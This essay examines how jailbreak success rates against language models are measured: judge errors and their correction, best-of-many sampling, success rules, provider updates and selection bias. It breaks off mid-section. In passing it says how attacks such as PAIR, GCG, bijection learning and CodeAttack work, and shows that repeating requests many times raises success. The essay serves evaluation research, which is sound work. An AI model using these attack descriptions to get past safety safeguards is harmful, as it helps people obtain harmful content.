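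In a further test, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests, 100 times each, to Llama 2. The share of requests with at least one success was 100% under the phrase list, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the language model. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. Rankings also depended on how many attempts each attack was allowed. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request led DeepInception by 32 points when it could generate up to 25 responses against DeepInception's one. It trailed by 50 points when both were limited to five responses, although the team had also cut its separate rewriting searches from five to one.

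Finding out which judge is right requires human labels. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two labelled sets. JailbreakQR has 400 responses from four older models and includes refusals. JailMeter-Eva has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini and leaves out refusals, so it contains more borderline cases. JADES, which splits each request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each, was the best judge on both sets. It agreed with people on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongREJECT came second and the HarmBench classifier third.

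The judges that give one overall verdict did worse. Mu used the same language model for five of the six judges, which makes the comparison of their instructions fairer, but the results don't describe the judges exactly as released. The same team built JADES and JailbreakQR, but JADES scored highest on the other set too.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compares the HarmBench classifier with three small language models on 596 responses that people had labelled for HarmBench. The classifier had a precision of 0.835, meaning that 83.5% of the responses it counted as successes were real successes, and it found 97.4% of all real successes. The language models had similar or higher precision, from 0.81 to 0.94, but found only 6% to 65% of the real successes. Gao's figures imply that 45% of the responses were real successes. The reported success rate would have been 53% using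 the classifier, and 36%, 8% and 3% using the three language models.

Small changes in presentation often changed the language models' verdicts. Gao added only a sentence of refusal to the start of harmful responses that each judge had correctly accepted. The language models reversed their verdict on 39% to 88% of these responses, and the classifier on 0.4%. The classifier was still vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, since an automated search with access to its internal calculations reversed 21 of 30 verdicts. These language models are much smaller than those that serious evaluations now use as judges, and Gao didn't tune their instructions.

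Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) report the most pessimistic result in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They attacked four open models with five methods on 100 HarmBench requests and collected 6,642 human labels. The average accuracy of four judges was only slightly above chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each attack and model.

That result comes from an unusually hard set of responses. To save money, the team labelled only responses that the small trained version of StrongREJECT had already accepted, which left out the easy refusals. The labels therefore provide little evidence of how a judge performs on everything a target produces, and none about the successes that StrongREJECT rejected. But its acceptances were unreliable. Human labellers considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses (22%) harmful, even though they gave credit for compliance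 when the information was wrong. Some of the attacks make thousands of attempts on a request, which gives false positives many chances to accumulate. When Schwinn and colleagues corrected for precision in one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate dropped to last place.

Some evaluators now use several judges. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), five language models from different companies recheck every apparent success, and at least four must agree. One judge on an earlier panel of three confirmed 99% to 100% of the cases, so its vote added almost nothing. A panel that only rechecks apparent successes can't recover successes that the first judge missed. Judges can also agree on a wrong verdict. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. When all the other judges were wrong about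 a response, the remaining judge's accuracy dropped to as low as 17%.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If a judge's error rates are known, simple algebra gives the rate it will report. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the share of failures that it accepts. With one response per request,

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate).

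Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

Mu's results for the JailbreakBench judge on JailMeter-Eva make a good example. The judge had a precision of 64.7% and an F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, of 69.6%. Since F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity), its sensitivity was

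0.696 × 0.647 / (2 × 0.647 − 0.696) = 0.753.

This means it accepted 55 of the 73 real successes. If those 55 were 64.7% of everything it accepted, it accepted 85 responses. The other 30 were false positives among 257 failures, a false-positive rate of 11.7%.

The true success rate in this set is 73 out of 330, or 22%, and the judge's measured rate is 85 out of 330, or 26%. The correction recovers the true rate: (0.258 − 0.117) / (0.753 − 0.117) = 0.22. With the same error rates, an attack that works 2% of the time would have a measured rate of 13%, more than six times the true rate. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of about 32%. Above that, the measured rate is too low, and an attack that works 80% of the time would have a measured rate of only 63%.

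The next table repeats the calculation for other judges. The first two rows use the 100 expert-labelled responses, the third uses Gao's 596, and the last two use JailMeter-Eva. Where a paper does not report an error rate, the table uses one calculated from the paper's precision, F1 score or accuracy.

| Judge | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Reading when the true rate is 2% | Reading when the true rate is 80% |
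|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 86.8% | 53.2% | 54% | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 86.8% | 4.8% | 6% | 70% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 16.0% | 18% | 81% |
| JailbreakBench instructions | 75.3% | 11.7% | 13% | 63% |
| JADES | 91.8% | 3.9% | 6% | 74% |

All five judges overstate the weak attack's success rate. The word list gets the strong attack's rate right only because its false positives offset the successes it misses. A lenient judge therefore narrows the gap between attacks and makes weak ones look much more competitive than they are.

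A judge's error rates often change from one set of responses to another, though these readings assume they don't. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) ran two judges on the same 12 million responses from a small model. One flagged 4.4% as unsafe and the other, the HarmBench classifier, flagged 0.3%, so the classifier can't have counted much more than 0.3% of the failures as successes. It counted 16% of the failures in Gao's set as successes, and the rate was probably lower here because most of the 12 million responses were easy to reject.

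How much a judge inflates an attack's success rate therefore also depends on why the attack is weak. Suppose a target refuses 90% of the time and a fifth of its other responses are real successes, for a true rate of 2%. A judge that never counts a refusal as a success, and otherwise has the JailbreakBench judge's error rates, would report 2.4%. It would report 13% only if the target always answered and 98% of the answers were useless. Inflation should be worst for attacks that suppress refusals but elicit little useful content, as the translated requests did on Nguyen and colleagues' small models.

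Gao recommends a simpler correction, multiplying the observed rate by the judge's precision. This is risky when the precision was measured on a different set of responses, because precision depends on the share of successes in the set. Gao's figure of 0.835 comes from a set in which 45% of responses were successes. If the true rate were 2%, a judge with the same error rates would report about 18%, and multiplying by 0.835 would only lower that to 15%. Measuring precision on the attack's own responses avoids this problem, but the correction still ignores successes that the judge missed.

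The Rogan–Gladen correction also adds noise. If the JailbreakBench judge accepts 13 responses out of 100, the corrected rate is 2%, but Lee and colleagues' 95% interval, which allows for uncertainty about the judge's error rates, runs from 0% to about 16%. More human labels narrow the interval. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 30% false-positive rate that accepts 30% of responses, about 200 labelled responses are enough for an interval less than ten points wide, provided the test is very large. When the true rate is low, responses that humans labelled as failed attacks are usually the most useful, because false positives then cause most of the uncertainty.

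No formula can recover the true success rate from the verdicts of a judge that can't tell successes from failures on the responses in question. If sensitivity is barely higher than the false-positive rate, the correction divides by their difference, which is close to zero, and becomes unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. For a judge with 54% accuracy on a balanced set, about the level that Schwinn and colleagues found, the difference is only 0.08, so the correction multiplies any error in the observed rate by more than twelve.

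The correction can also give impossible rates. Correcting a reported rate of 94% with the JailbreakBench judge's error rates gives an estimated true rate of 129%. This means either that the error rates don't apply to the responses being judged or that the reported rate counts the best of several attempts.

### When the stricter judge is wrong

A lower success rate is not necessarily more accurate. One of Gao's judges would have reported 3% where people found 45%. Without the human labels, that judge would have seemed strict rather than inaccurate. Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement between two judges doesn't show which one is wrong. The judges may be using different definitions of success.

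The right definition of success depends on the harm. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs correct and specific information, so a fluent but false answer is a failure. With a threatening letter, the text itself may do the harm, and factual accuracy hardly matters. A judge that requires technical detail could therefore miss a usable threatening letter, and one that checks for hostile language could accept useless weapon instructions. But some responses, including the 31 that only translated the request, fail under any sensible definition.

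Human labels also depend on how success is defined. Souly and colleagues told their labellers to take off points for factual errors, while Schwinn and colleagues told theirs to ignore them. On JailbreakQR, Mu counted partial successes as successes. The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects a rate towards whichever standard the labellers used, so two teams could correct the same rate properly and still get different results.

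## Rates that answer different questions: attempts, success rules and target models

Two teams using a perfect judge could report success rates of 1% and 98% for the same attack on the same model if one team allowed a single attempt per request and the other allowed 392. Both rates would be correct, and the gap would be due only to the number of attempts allowed.

### When two rates can be compared

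Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of success rates don't support the conclusions that people draw from them. The argument has four premises:

1. Anyone who says that one attack is stronger than another, or one model safer, is making a claim that goes beyond the responses in the test. The claim compares two underlying probabilities of success, and the measured rates are only evidence about them.
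2. The comparison between those two probabilities has to bear on the claim. The paper calls this conceptual coherence.
3. Each measured rate has to be a valid measurement of its own probability. The paper calls this measurement validity.
4. Many published comparisons fail one or both of these conditions.

In the paper's notation, the underlying probability depends on a true success criterion s, a distribution D of harmful requests, and the conditions C of the attack. Let Q be a request drawn from D, and let R₁, R₂, … be the target's responses to it under C. The probabilities for one try and for K tries are

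α₁ = P[s(R₁, Q) = 1] and α_K = P[s(Rₖ, Q) = 1 for at least one k ≤ K].

Coherence depends on whether the two probabilities are worth comparing. Validity depends on how well the judge approximates s and how well the test requests represent D.

The two conditions together are enough for a fair comparison, but they aren't always necessary. Suppose one attack succeeds on 90% of requests with a single try and another succeeds on 30% of the same requests with 392 tries. These rates estimate different quantities, but the first attack is clearly stronger because extra tries could not have lowered its rate. A mismatch makes the comparison unreliable when it favours the attack with the higher rate.

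The main example in the paper by Chouldechova and colleagues compares two attacks on Llama 2 13B. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who introduced the Generation Exploitation attack in 2023, reported a success rate of 89% for it and 31% for GCG, an automated search for text to append to the request. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and samples eight responses under each of 49 settings of the target, 392 in all. A scoring model then picks one response for the judge. GCG ran for 500 search steps, but only the response from the last step went to the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also count a success for GCG if any of 392 versions of its added text worked.

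They then repeated the Generation Exploitation experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 requests, taking 49 responses under each of the 49 settings. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% under almost all settings. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a single try, but more requests had at least a small chance, and 49 tries were often enough for at least one to succeed. The models' apparent weakness therefore came mostly from the number of tries rather than the settings.

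This also means that repeating an unaltered request can rival elaborate attacks. Chu and colleagues allowed about 50 tries for each of their 17 attacks, but only one for the unaltered requests. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high temperature, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of them. In the earlier tests, the best of the 17 attacks reached 88% on that model, and many others were below 60%. However, the two teams used different judges. High temperatures also produce more incoherent text, which some judges count as successes, as happened when Nguyen and colleagues repeated unaltered requests.

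Papers can use the same name for different success rules. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for a rule that counts a request as a success if any version of the attack works on it, while another paper uses it for the success rate of the single best prompt across all requests. If two prompts each work on a different half of the requests, the first rule gives 100% and the second 50%.

Two rates can also estimate the same quantity and still be invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests that Chu and colleagues had filed under political activities, the category with the very high rates. They judged that one request asked for something OpenAI's policy clearly prohibits, seven were borderline, and two were harmless. Several of the ten only ask whether the model could do something. A high success rate on such requests is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

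A judge's errors can also differ between models. Suppose that an attack really works half the time on each of two models, and that the judge classifies 80% of responses from each correctly. On one model it labels 90% of successes and 30% of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the other it labels 76% of successes and 16% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. The models appear to differ by 14 points, although they are equally vulnerable and the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which two judges often misclassified one style of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

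### How success grows with the number of tries

Suppose each try on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − p, so all K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K. Therefore

P(at least one success in K tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 1% and K = 392, the chance that every try fails is 0.99³⁹², or about 2%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 98%. A success rate of 89% over 392 tries would need a chance of only 0.56% per try. The formula doesn't fit attacks that rewrite their prompt after each refusal, because later tries may have better chances than the first.

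The formula also fails when requests differ in difficulty. Suppose half the requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average chance is still 1%, but the success rate after 392 tries is 50%, because more tries don't help with the impossible half. When requests differ and there is more than one try, putting the average chance into the formula always gives too high an answer, because the easier requests tend to succeed early and later tries go increasingly to the hard ones.

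For any single request, the chance that every try fails drops exponentially with the number of tries. In real data, however, the failure rate averaged over many requests often follows a power law, so each doubling of the tries removes roughly the same fraction of the remaining failures. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that this happens when enough requests have a chance of success close to zero on each try.

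Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this variation to forecast success rates. They assume that the chances per try follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, here called a and b. A small a means that many requests have chances close to zero. Averaging (1 − p)^K over this distribution gives the expected success rate after K tries:

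ASR(K) = 1 − [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + K) / Γ(a + b + K)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractional numbers. When K is large, this is close to

ASR(K) ≈ 1 − [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × K^(−a).

Making ten times as many tries therefore multiplies the share of failures by 10^(−a). The table uses a = 0.4 and b = 4, values from one of the team's simulations, which give an average chance of success of 9.1% per try.

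| Tries per request | Beta model | Every request has a 9.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | over 99.9% |

To make a forecast, the team runs n tries on every request, estimates a from the number of successes on each, and starts from the rate it has already observed:

predicted ASR(K) = 1 − [1 − ASR(n)] × (n / K)^a.

If 60% of requests have succeeded within 100 tries and a is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.4 × 0.398, or 84%.

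The team tested this on 159 HarmBench requests, with three attacks, two target models and two judges. Using 100 samples per request, or 15,900 for each combination of attack, model and judge, its method forecast the success rate at 1,000 tries with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The baseline also works request by request, but it assumes that each request's observed success rate is its true rate. A request with a true chance of 0.5% has a 61% probability of producing no successes in 100 tries. The baseline would then treat success as impossible, although at least one of 1,000 tries would almost certainly succeed. As a result, its forecasts were too low in 11 of the 12 combinations and exact in the other, where the true rate was 100%.

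The ranking of attacks can also depend on how many tries each is allowed. On GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters letters started behind one that uses a trained model to write its prompts, but had overtaken it by 15 tries. At 1,000 tries, its success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the other attack, as judged by the HarmBench classifier.

The forecast depends on how many requests are almost impossible, and 100 tries are too few to distinguish a zero chance of success from a one-in-10,000 chance. The basic Beta model implies that every request will eventually succeed. Feng and colleagues also give a version in which a fixed share never succeeds, so the rate levels off below 100%.

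Others dispute the shape of the curve. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that the failure rate can fall exponentially when a strong attack is used on a weak model, because even the safest request then has a real chance of success on each try. *Escaping Alignment* reports that success rates don't follow a clean power law either, and attributes the exponential part of the curve to the limited size of the test sets. A finite set always has a hardest request, and if that request has any chance of success, the failure rate must eventually fall exponentially. The good forecasts at 1,000 tries are therefore weak evidence about success rates at a million.

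The model also can't convert a published any-of-50 rate into a one-try rate without the number of successes on each request, because a single rate can't determine both a and b. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often don't define their success rule clearly, and that the released code often leaves out the calculation.

### False positives over many tries

The forecasts predict the success rate as measured by a particular judge, so they include that judge's mistakes. For the letter-altering attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate after 1,000 tries was 97.6% according to one judge and 88.0% according to the other.

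Suppose none of the tries is a real success, and the judge accepts each failure with probability f, independently. The same arithmetic applies:

reported rate = 1 − (1 − f)^K.

Mu measured a false-positive rate of 5.8% for JADES on the JailbreakQR responses, the lowest of six judges. With that judge, the reported success rate over 20 worthless tries would be 1 − 0.942²⁰, or about 70%. With a 1% false-positive rate, it would be 98% over 392 worthless tries, the same as a perfect judge would give an attack that works on 1% of tries.

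Many judges wrongly flag more than 5.8% of safe responses. The evaluator in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which was tuned to avoid missing hazardous responses, flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If its errors were independent, five attempts that produced only safe responses would still be counted as a successful jailbreak 91% of the time. The benchmark grades each system against a fixed reference to cancel some of this error, but this works only to the extent that the judge makes similar errors on both.

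In practice, a judge's errors are not fully independent. A target often responds to the same request in similar ways, so a judge that misclassifies one response will probably misclassify the next, and one that recognises a standard refusal will usually recognise it every time. The human audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy differed widely between requests.

This clustering slows the accumulation of false positives for the same reason that unequal difficulty slows the growth of real successes. Suppose the average false-positive rate is 5.8% and each request gets 20 worthless tries. If the judge always counts responses to 5.8% of the requests as successes, and no others, the reported rate stays at 5.8%. If it wrongly counts 29% of responses to a fifth of the requests, the reported rate is 20%. The rate reaches 70% only if the errors are independent and equally likely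 on every request. The true inflation could be anywhere in this range, so an error rate measured on single responses isn't enough to correct a rate that counts a success on any of K tries.

The inflation could be even greater for attacks that use the judge's verdicts to guide their search, since the search may find responses that the judge wrongly counts as successes.

There is also evidence that many tries can make a success rate more trustworthy. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) used human labels to adjust for false positives, and found that the adjustment often changed rates based on many tries less than rates based on one. Most runs with many tries contained several responses that the judge had accepted, and only one had to be a real success for the run to count. This reasoning is weaker if the judge's errors cluster by request, since all the accepted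 responses to a request could then be wrong. The finding still supports the advice in *A Coin Flip for Safety* to collect several accepted responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

### Any try or every check

Counting any success suits an attacker who needs one good answer and can recognise it. Someone who wants to know whether a jailbreak prompt works reliably needs a stricter rule. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) counts a prompt as successful only if a judge returns a harmful verdict in all k checks. If each check independently returns a harmful verdict with probability p, the prompt succeeds with probability p^k. With p = 50% and ten checks, the success rate is 0.1% under this rule and 99.9% if one harmful verdict is enough.

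Monteuuis and colleagues tested four attacks on five open models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, using two sizes of Meta's Llama Guard as judges. Using ten checks instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same. They conclude that published rates are "systematically inflated".

The drop seems to measure how often the judge gives different verdicts on the same response, so it doesn't establish that the attacks themselves are unreliable. When the team set the judge's temperature to zero, so that it always gave the same verdict on the same response, the drop vanished. If each of the ten checks had used a new response from the target, some prompts should have failed on a later check even with a deterministic judge. The checks therefore seem to have reused a single response for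 each prompt.

The stricter rule also lowers rates by construction, since a prompt can't pass ten checks without passing the first. If an attack always works and a judge accepts each of its responses 97% of the time, one check gives a success rate of 97% and ten checks give 0.97¹⁰, or 74%. That 23-point drop is within the range the team observed, but in this example the one-check rate is nearly right and the ten-check rate is much too low.

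The paper also says in its introduction that raising the judge's temperature inflates one-check rates by up to 54 points, but says in its results that doing so lowers rates by 15 to 54 points. The largest change, from 86% to 32%, was for one attack under the ten-check rule, so it isn't evidence that one-check rates are inflated.

A search that stops at the first harmful verdict could still produce real inflation, because a noisy judge will label some borderline responses harmful by chance. The best test would compare the verdict that ended the search with a single new verdict on the same response. Monteuuis and colleagues have indirect evidence of this problem. When they required ten harmful verdicts during the search instead of one, the later ten-check rate rose by 12 to 30 points, which suggests that the looser search had kept many borderline cases.

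It is unclear how many requests the team tested. The main text refers to a set of ten, while the appendix gives 1,000. If it was ten, the reported drops are rough estimates, because one changed verdict moves the rate by ten percentage points. The team ran each attack with five random seeds, but repeating the same ten requests gives little evidence of how the attack does on others.

### Target models that change after publication

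A success rate estimates the probability that a jailbreak works on a particular target model. If the provider changes the model, a new test estimates a different probability, even if the requests, the number of attempts allowed and the judge are the same. So the much lower rates that Fang and colleagues found on GPT-5.1 don't show errors in papers about earlier models.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* left out proprietary models partly because providers often update or withdraw them without notice. A team that sends requests to the same model name a year later may therefore be testing a different model. Even models with similar training can have different weaknesses, as *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports.

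But a few changed responses aren't enough to show that the provider has changed the model. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature zero, which many people expect to give identical answers. The exact-match rate between answers was 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 but 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. A provider's update is a more convincing explanation when the success rate drops by more than it normally varies between repeated runs of the same version.

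The meaning of a low rate on an updated model depends on how the provider achieved it. If new training made the model refuse harmful requests more reliably, the low rate reflects a real improvement. If the provider only blocked the exact prompts in a paper, the rate for those prompts does fall, but a slightly altered version of the attack may still work. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a related problem, in which developers train a new version on the test itself. That version may score very well on the test, but its score no longer validly measures safety on other requests. A team can check for both problems by generating new attack prompts and using requests the provider hasn't seen.

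A lower rate counts against the original result only if the target model is the same. Researchers can confirm this most easily with open-weight models, because anyone can keep a copy of the exact version. With proprietary models, they need a dated version that the provider still offers and hasn't altered. Even with the same model, a lower rate casts doubt on the original measurement only if the reproduction's other settings match and its program is sound.

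If the old version of the model is no longer available, a second team can still rescore the stored responses with a better judge to find out how many of the original successes were real, without rerunning the attack. If most were real, a low rate on today's model doesn't undermine the old result. It would still count against any claim in the old paper that the attack would also work on later models.

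## Choosing the best result and tuning on the test

A success rate can be too high even with a perfect judge and a clearly stated question, because researchers usually try several versions of an attack and tend to use the best version's success rate as the headline figure.

### The best of ten equal variants

Suppose a team tests K variants of an attack on the same number of requests, and every variant has the same true success rate p. Each measured rate equals p plus a chance error with standard error σ. These errors roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. On average, the largest of K independent errors is κ(K) standard errors above zero, where κ(K) is a known constant. Therefore

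expected rate of the best variant = p + κ(K) × σ.

The second term, the winner's curse, is σ multiplied by a constant that depends on the number of variants tried. The constant is 0 for one variant, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. At a true rate of 80%, σ is 5.66 percentage points on 50 requests and 1.75 points on 520. If the errors are independent, the best of ten variants should come out about 8.7 points too high on 50 requests and 2.7 points too high on 520. These figures use a normal approximation, which is slightly off this close to 100%. An exact calculation for 50 requests gives 8.3 points.

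Going from ten variants to twenty adds only about a fifth to the bias, while using four times as many requests halves it. Beyer and colleagues point out that the common test sets have only 100 to 500 requests, and that 75 successes out of 150 are compatible with any true rate from about 42% to 58%. They also defend small tests, which need few resources and can show that an attack works if the effect is large. But a small test doesn't help a team choose among ten similar variants, whose real differences may be smaller than the noise.

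Retesting the winner on new requests removes this bias, and *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a search that nearly does this. The team ran 1,500 variants against four models on eight requests from each of five domains. If a variant succeeded on at least half of the eight for a given model and domain, the team retested it there on 24. A variant with a true success rate of 25% would pass the first screen 11% of the time, but it would succeed on at least half of 24 new requests less than 1% of the time. However, the 24 seem to include the original eight, so successes from the first screen count again in the second. If so, about 4% of the 25% variants that passed the first screen would also pass the second.

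### Variants tested on the same requests

Teams normally test all their variants on the same requests, so the errors aren't independent. An unusually easy set of requests raises every variant's rate together and gives none of them an advantage. Only the part of the error that differs between variants can affect which one wins. If the errors of any two variants have correlation ρ, the winner's curse becomes

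κ(K) × σ × √(1 − ρ).

With a correlation of 0.75, the 8.7 points become about 4.4.

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the effect in their own software, which automatically searches for a good prediction model for tabular data. The original program scored every candidate on the test data and reported the best score. They reran the search and recorded which candidate they would have chosen using a separate validation set. Choosing on the test data raised the reported accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points on average, compared with the 1.30 points they had calculated for independent errors. It made no difference on two thirds of the datasets.

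Shared test data probably explains only part of that gap. Their calculation replaces κ(K) with √(2 ln K), which is too high, and assumes 40 candidates, while the new runs had a median of 16. With the exact constant for 16 candidates, the prediction drops to about 0.85 points. The measured figure is also smaller because the winner is compared with a well-chosen candidate instead of an average one.

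Language model leaderboards also test every model on the same tasks. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the winner's curse on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and recorded how far the winner's score exceeded its score on all the tasks. The estimates range from 0.09 points on a benchmark with 988 tasks to 3.86 points on one with 50. In a separate check, they picked a leader on half of the tasks and scored it again on the other half. Their correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

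On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the two tied leaders scored 79.2%, which the team estimates is 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that. The method couldn't clearly separate the top 13 models. If those 13 models were equally good and had independent errors, the winner's curse would inflate the top score by about 3.0 points. Shared tasks and real differences between the models presumably account for most of the gap between 3.0 and 0.9.

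Jailbreak variants may benefit less from being tested on the same requests. In the attack PAIR, a second language model keeps revising the prompt. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran PAIR with each of the three instruction templates its creators released. If all three templates worked on the same requests, combining them would not raise the success rate. If success with one template were unrelated to success with another, multiplying their failure rates would give the share of requests on which all three fail. The table compares the combined success rate under that second assumption with the measured one.

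| Target model | Rounds of revision | Rates of the three templates | Combined rate if unrelated | Measured combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 19%, 17%, 24% | 49% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 42%, 31%, 47% | 79% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 53%, 55%, 69% | 93% | 88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 28%, 31%, 35% | 68% | 66% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2 | 53%, 56%, 61% | 92% | 88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3 | 61%, 64%, 75% | 96% | 93% |

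The templates' successes are nearly unrelated, so their errors are only weakly correlated, and testing them on the same requests does little to reduce the winner's curse. This evidence comes from only one attack on two small models. PAIR's prompts can also vary from run to run, so even two runs of the same template might succeed on different requests.

### Settings that really differ

Some settings of an attack work much better than others. CodeAttack disguises a request as a programming task, and Maple and colleagues note that its success rate on Claude 2 was 24% with one programming language and 74% with another. Even with only 50 requests, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 20 points, so most of this 50-point gap must be real. A second team should get a rate near 74% if it uses the better language, but might get only a third of that if it uses the other.

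Maple and colleagues tested nine configurations of PAIR and 36 of bijection learning, an attack that teaches the target model a made-up code and then sends the request in that code. They used 100 HarmBench requests and judged the responses with the HarmBench classifier.

| Attack and target model | Best configuration | Mean of all configurations | Requests on which at least one worked |
|---|---|---|---|
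| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 40% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 52% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 81% | 16% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 3% | 43% |

The best configuration's success rate is far above the mean, so reporting it alone can overstate how well the attack works with an arbitrary choice of settings. It can also understate the danger to the model, because the best configuration's rate is 18 to 33 points below the share of requests on which at least one configuration works. A defender who saw only the 17% for Llama would overlook another 26 requests out of 100 on which some configuration of the same attack worked.

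The team measures how unrepresentative a headline rate is by subtracting the mean rate from the best rate, then dividing by the best rate. For bijection learning on Mistral, the result is 0.80, but it depends heavily on which configurations the researchers include. On all three models, the best configuration left every letter of the alphabet unchanged, so it was hardly a code. The mean is low mostly because of the configurations with a real code, which small models may fail to read. Counting only the six configurations that left the letters unchanged lowers the measure to 0.19.

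The gap between the best rate and the mean also differs from the winner's curse, because much of it would remain in a second test. With three rounds of revision on Mistral, PAIR's best template scored 10 points above the average of the three. If the templates were equally good, the best would still score about 4 points above the average by chance.

Some of the 18 to 33 points probably come from extra attempts. Combining three PAIR templates takes three searches, and combining all the bijection configurations takes 36 attempts per request. Rerunning the best configuration equally often would show how much the variety itself adds, but the team didn't do this. False positives can also accumulate over 36 attempts, though they are probably a minor problem on Llama and Qwen, where the judge rejected all 2,400 responses from 24 of the configurations.

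Maple and colleagues discuss the objection that papers should report the best rate because it represents what an attacker can do. They agree that it correctly describes the strongest single configuration, but whether it describes an attacker depends on what the attacker knows. Someone with one try and no idea which configuration suits the target can expect a rate near the mean. Someone who can try every configuration and recognise a useful answer will get the combined rate. The best rate applies to an attacker who already knows the best configuration and never uses another.

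### Baselines that get less effort

Selection can be especially misleading when it favours one side of a comparison. Suppose a new attack and an old one are equally strong, but a team reports the best of ten variants of the new attack and runs the old one only once. If the errors are independent, the new attack will match or beat the old one at least ten times in eleven.

Beyer and colleagues say this imbalance is common. Researchers usually run GCG, the automated search for text to append to a request, with its default settings. These use many steps, which makes GCG look slow and computationally demanding, although it can reach substantial success rates with far fewer. Small faults in the implementation can also weaken a baseline. In one of the team's experiments, mishandling a whitespace character lowered GCG's success rate by 28%. Researchers would probably look for such a fault if their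 own attack did badly, but they have less reason to look when a competitor's does. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at the same budget or at the same success rate.

Zhang and Zhao's rerun suggests that unequal effort can matter more than choosing on the test data. On the datasets they reran, their program had originally beaten two established ones 59.4% of the time. After they moved the selection to validation data and gave all three programs equal computing resources, it won 34.3% of the time and no longer had a significant lead over either of the others. They attribute 4.8 points of the drop to the selection rule and most of the rest to unequal computing.

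### Tuning over many rounds

Adaptive tuning means changing an attack in response to its test results and then testing it again. Some of what a team learns this way is about the target model, such as which kinds of disguise it fails to recognise. A real attacker with similar access and budget could learn the same things and use them on other requests, so the success rate should include this gain. But the team may also learn which wordings happen to work on its 50 test requests, or which useless responses its judge accepts. Those gains don't carry over to new requests or a better judge.

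The most detailed measurements of tuning to test items come from outside jailbreak research. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for ordinary tasks, such as classifying questions or solving school mathematics problems. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small selection set. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 held-out items. By the end, the score on the selection set was 13 to 20 points above the held-out accuracy with 16 selection items, and 1 to 5 points above it with 256.

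To describe a single round, they borrow the breeder's equation from genetics:

R = h² × S.

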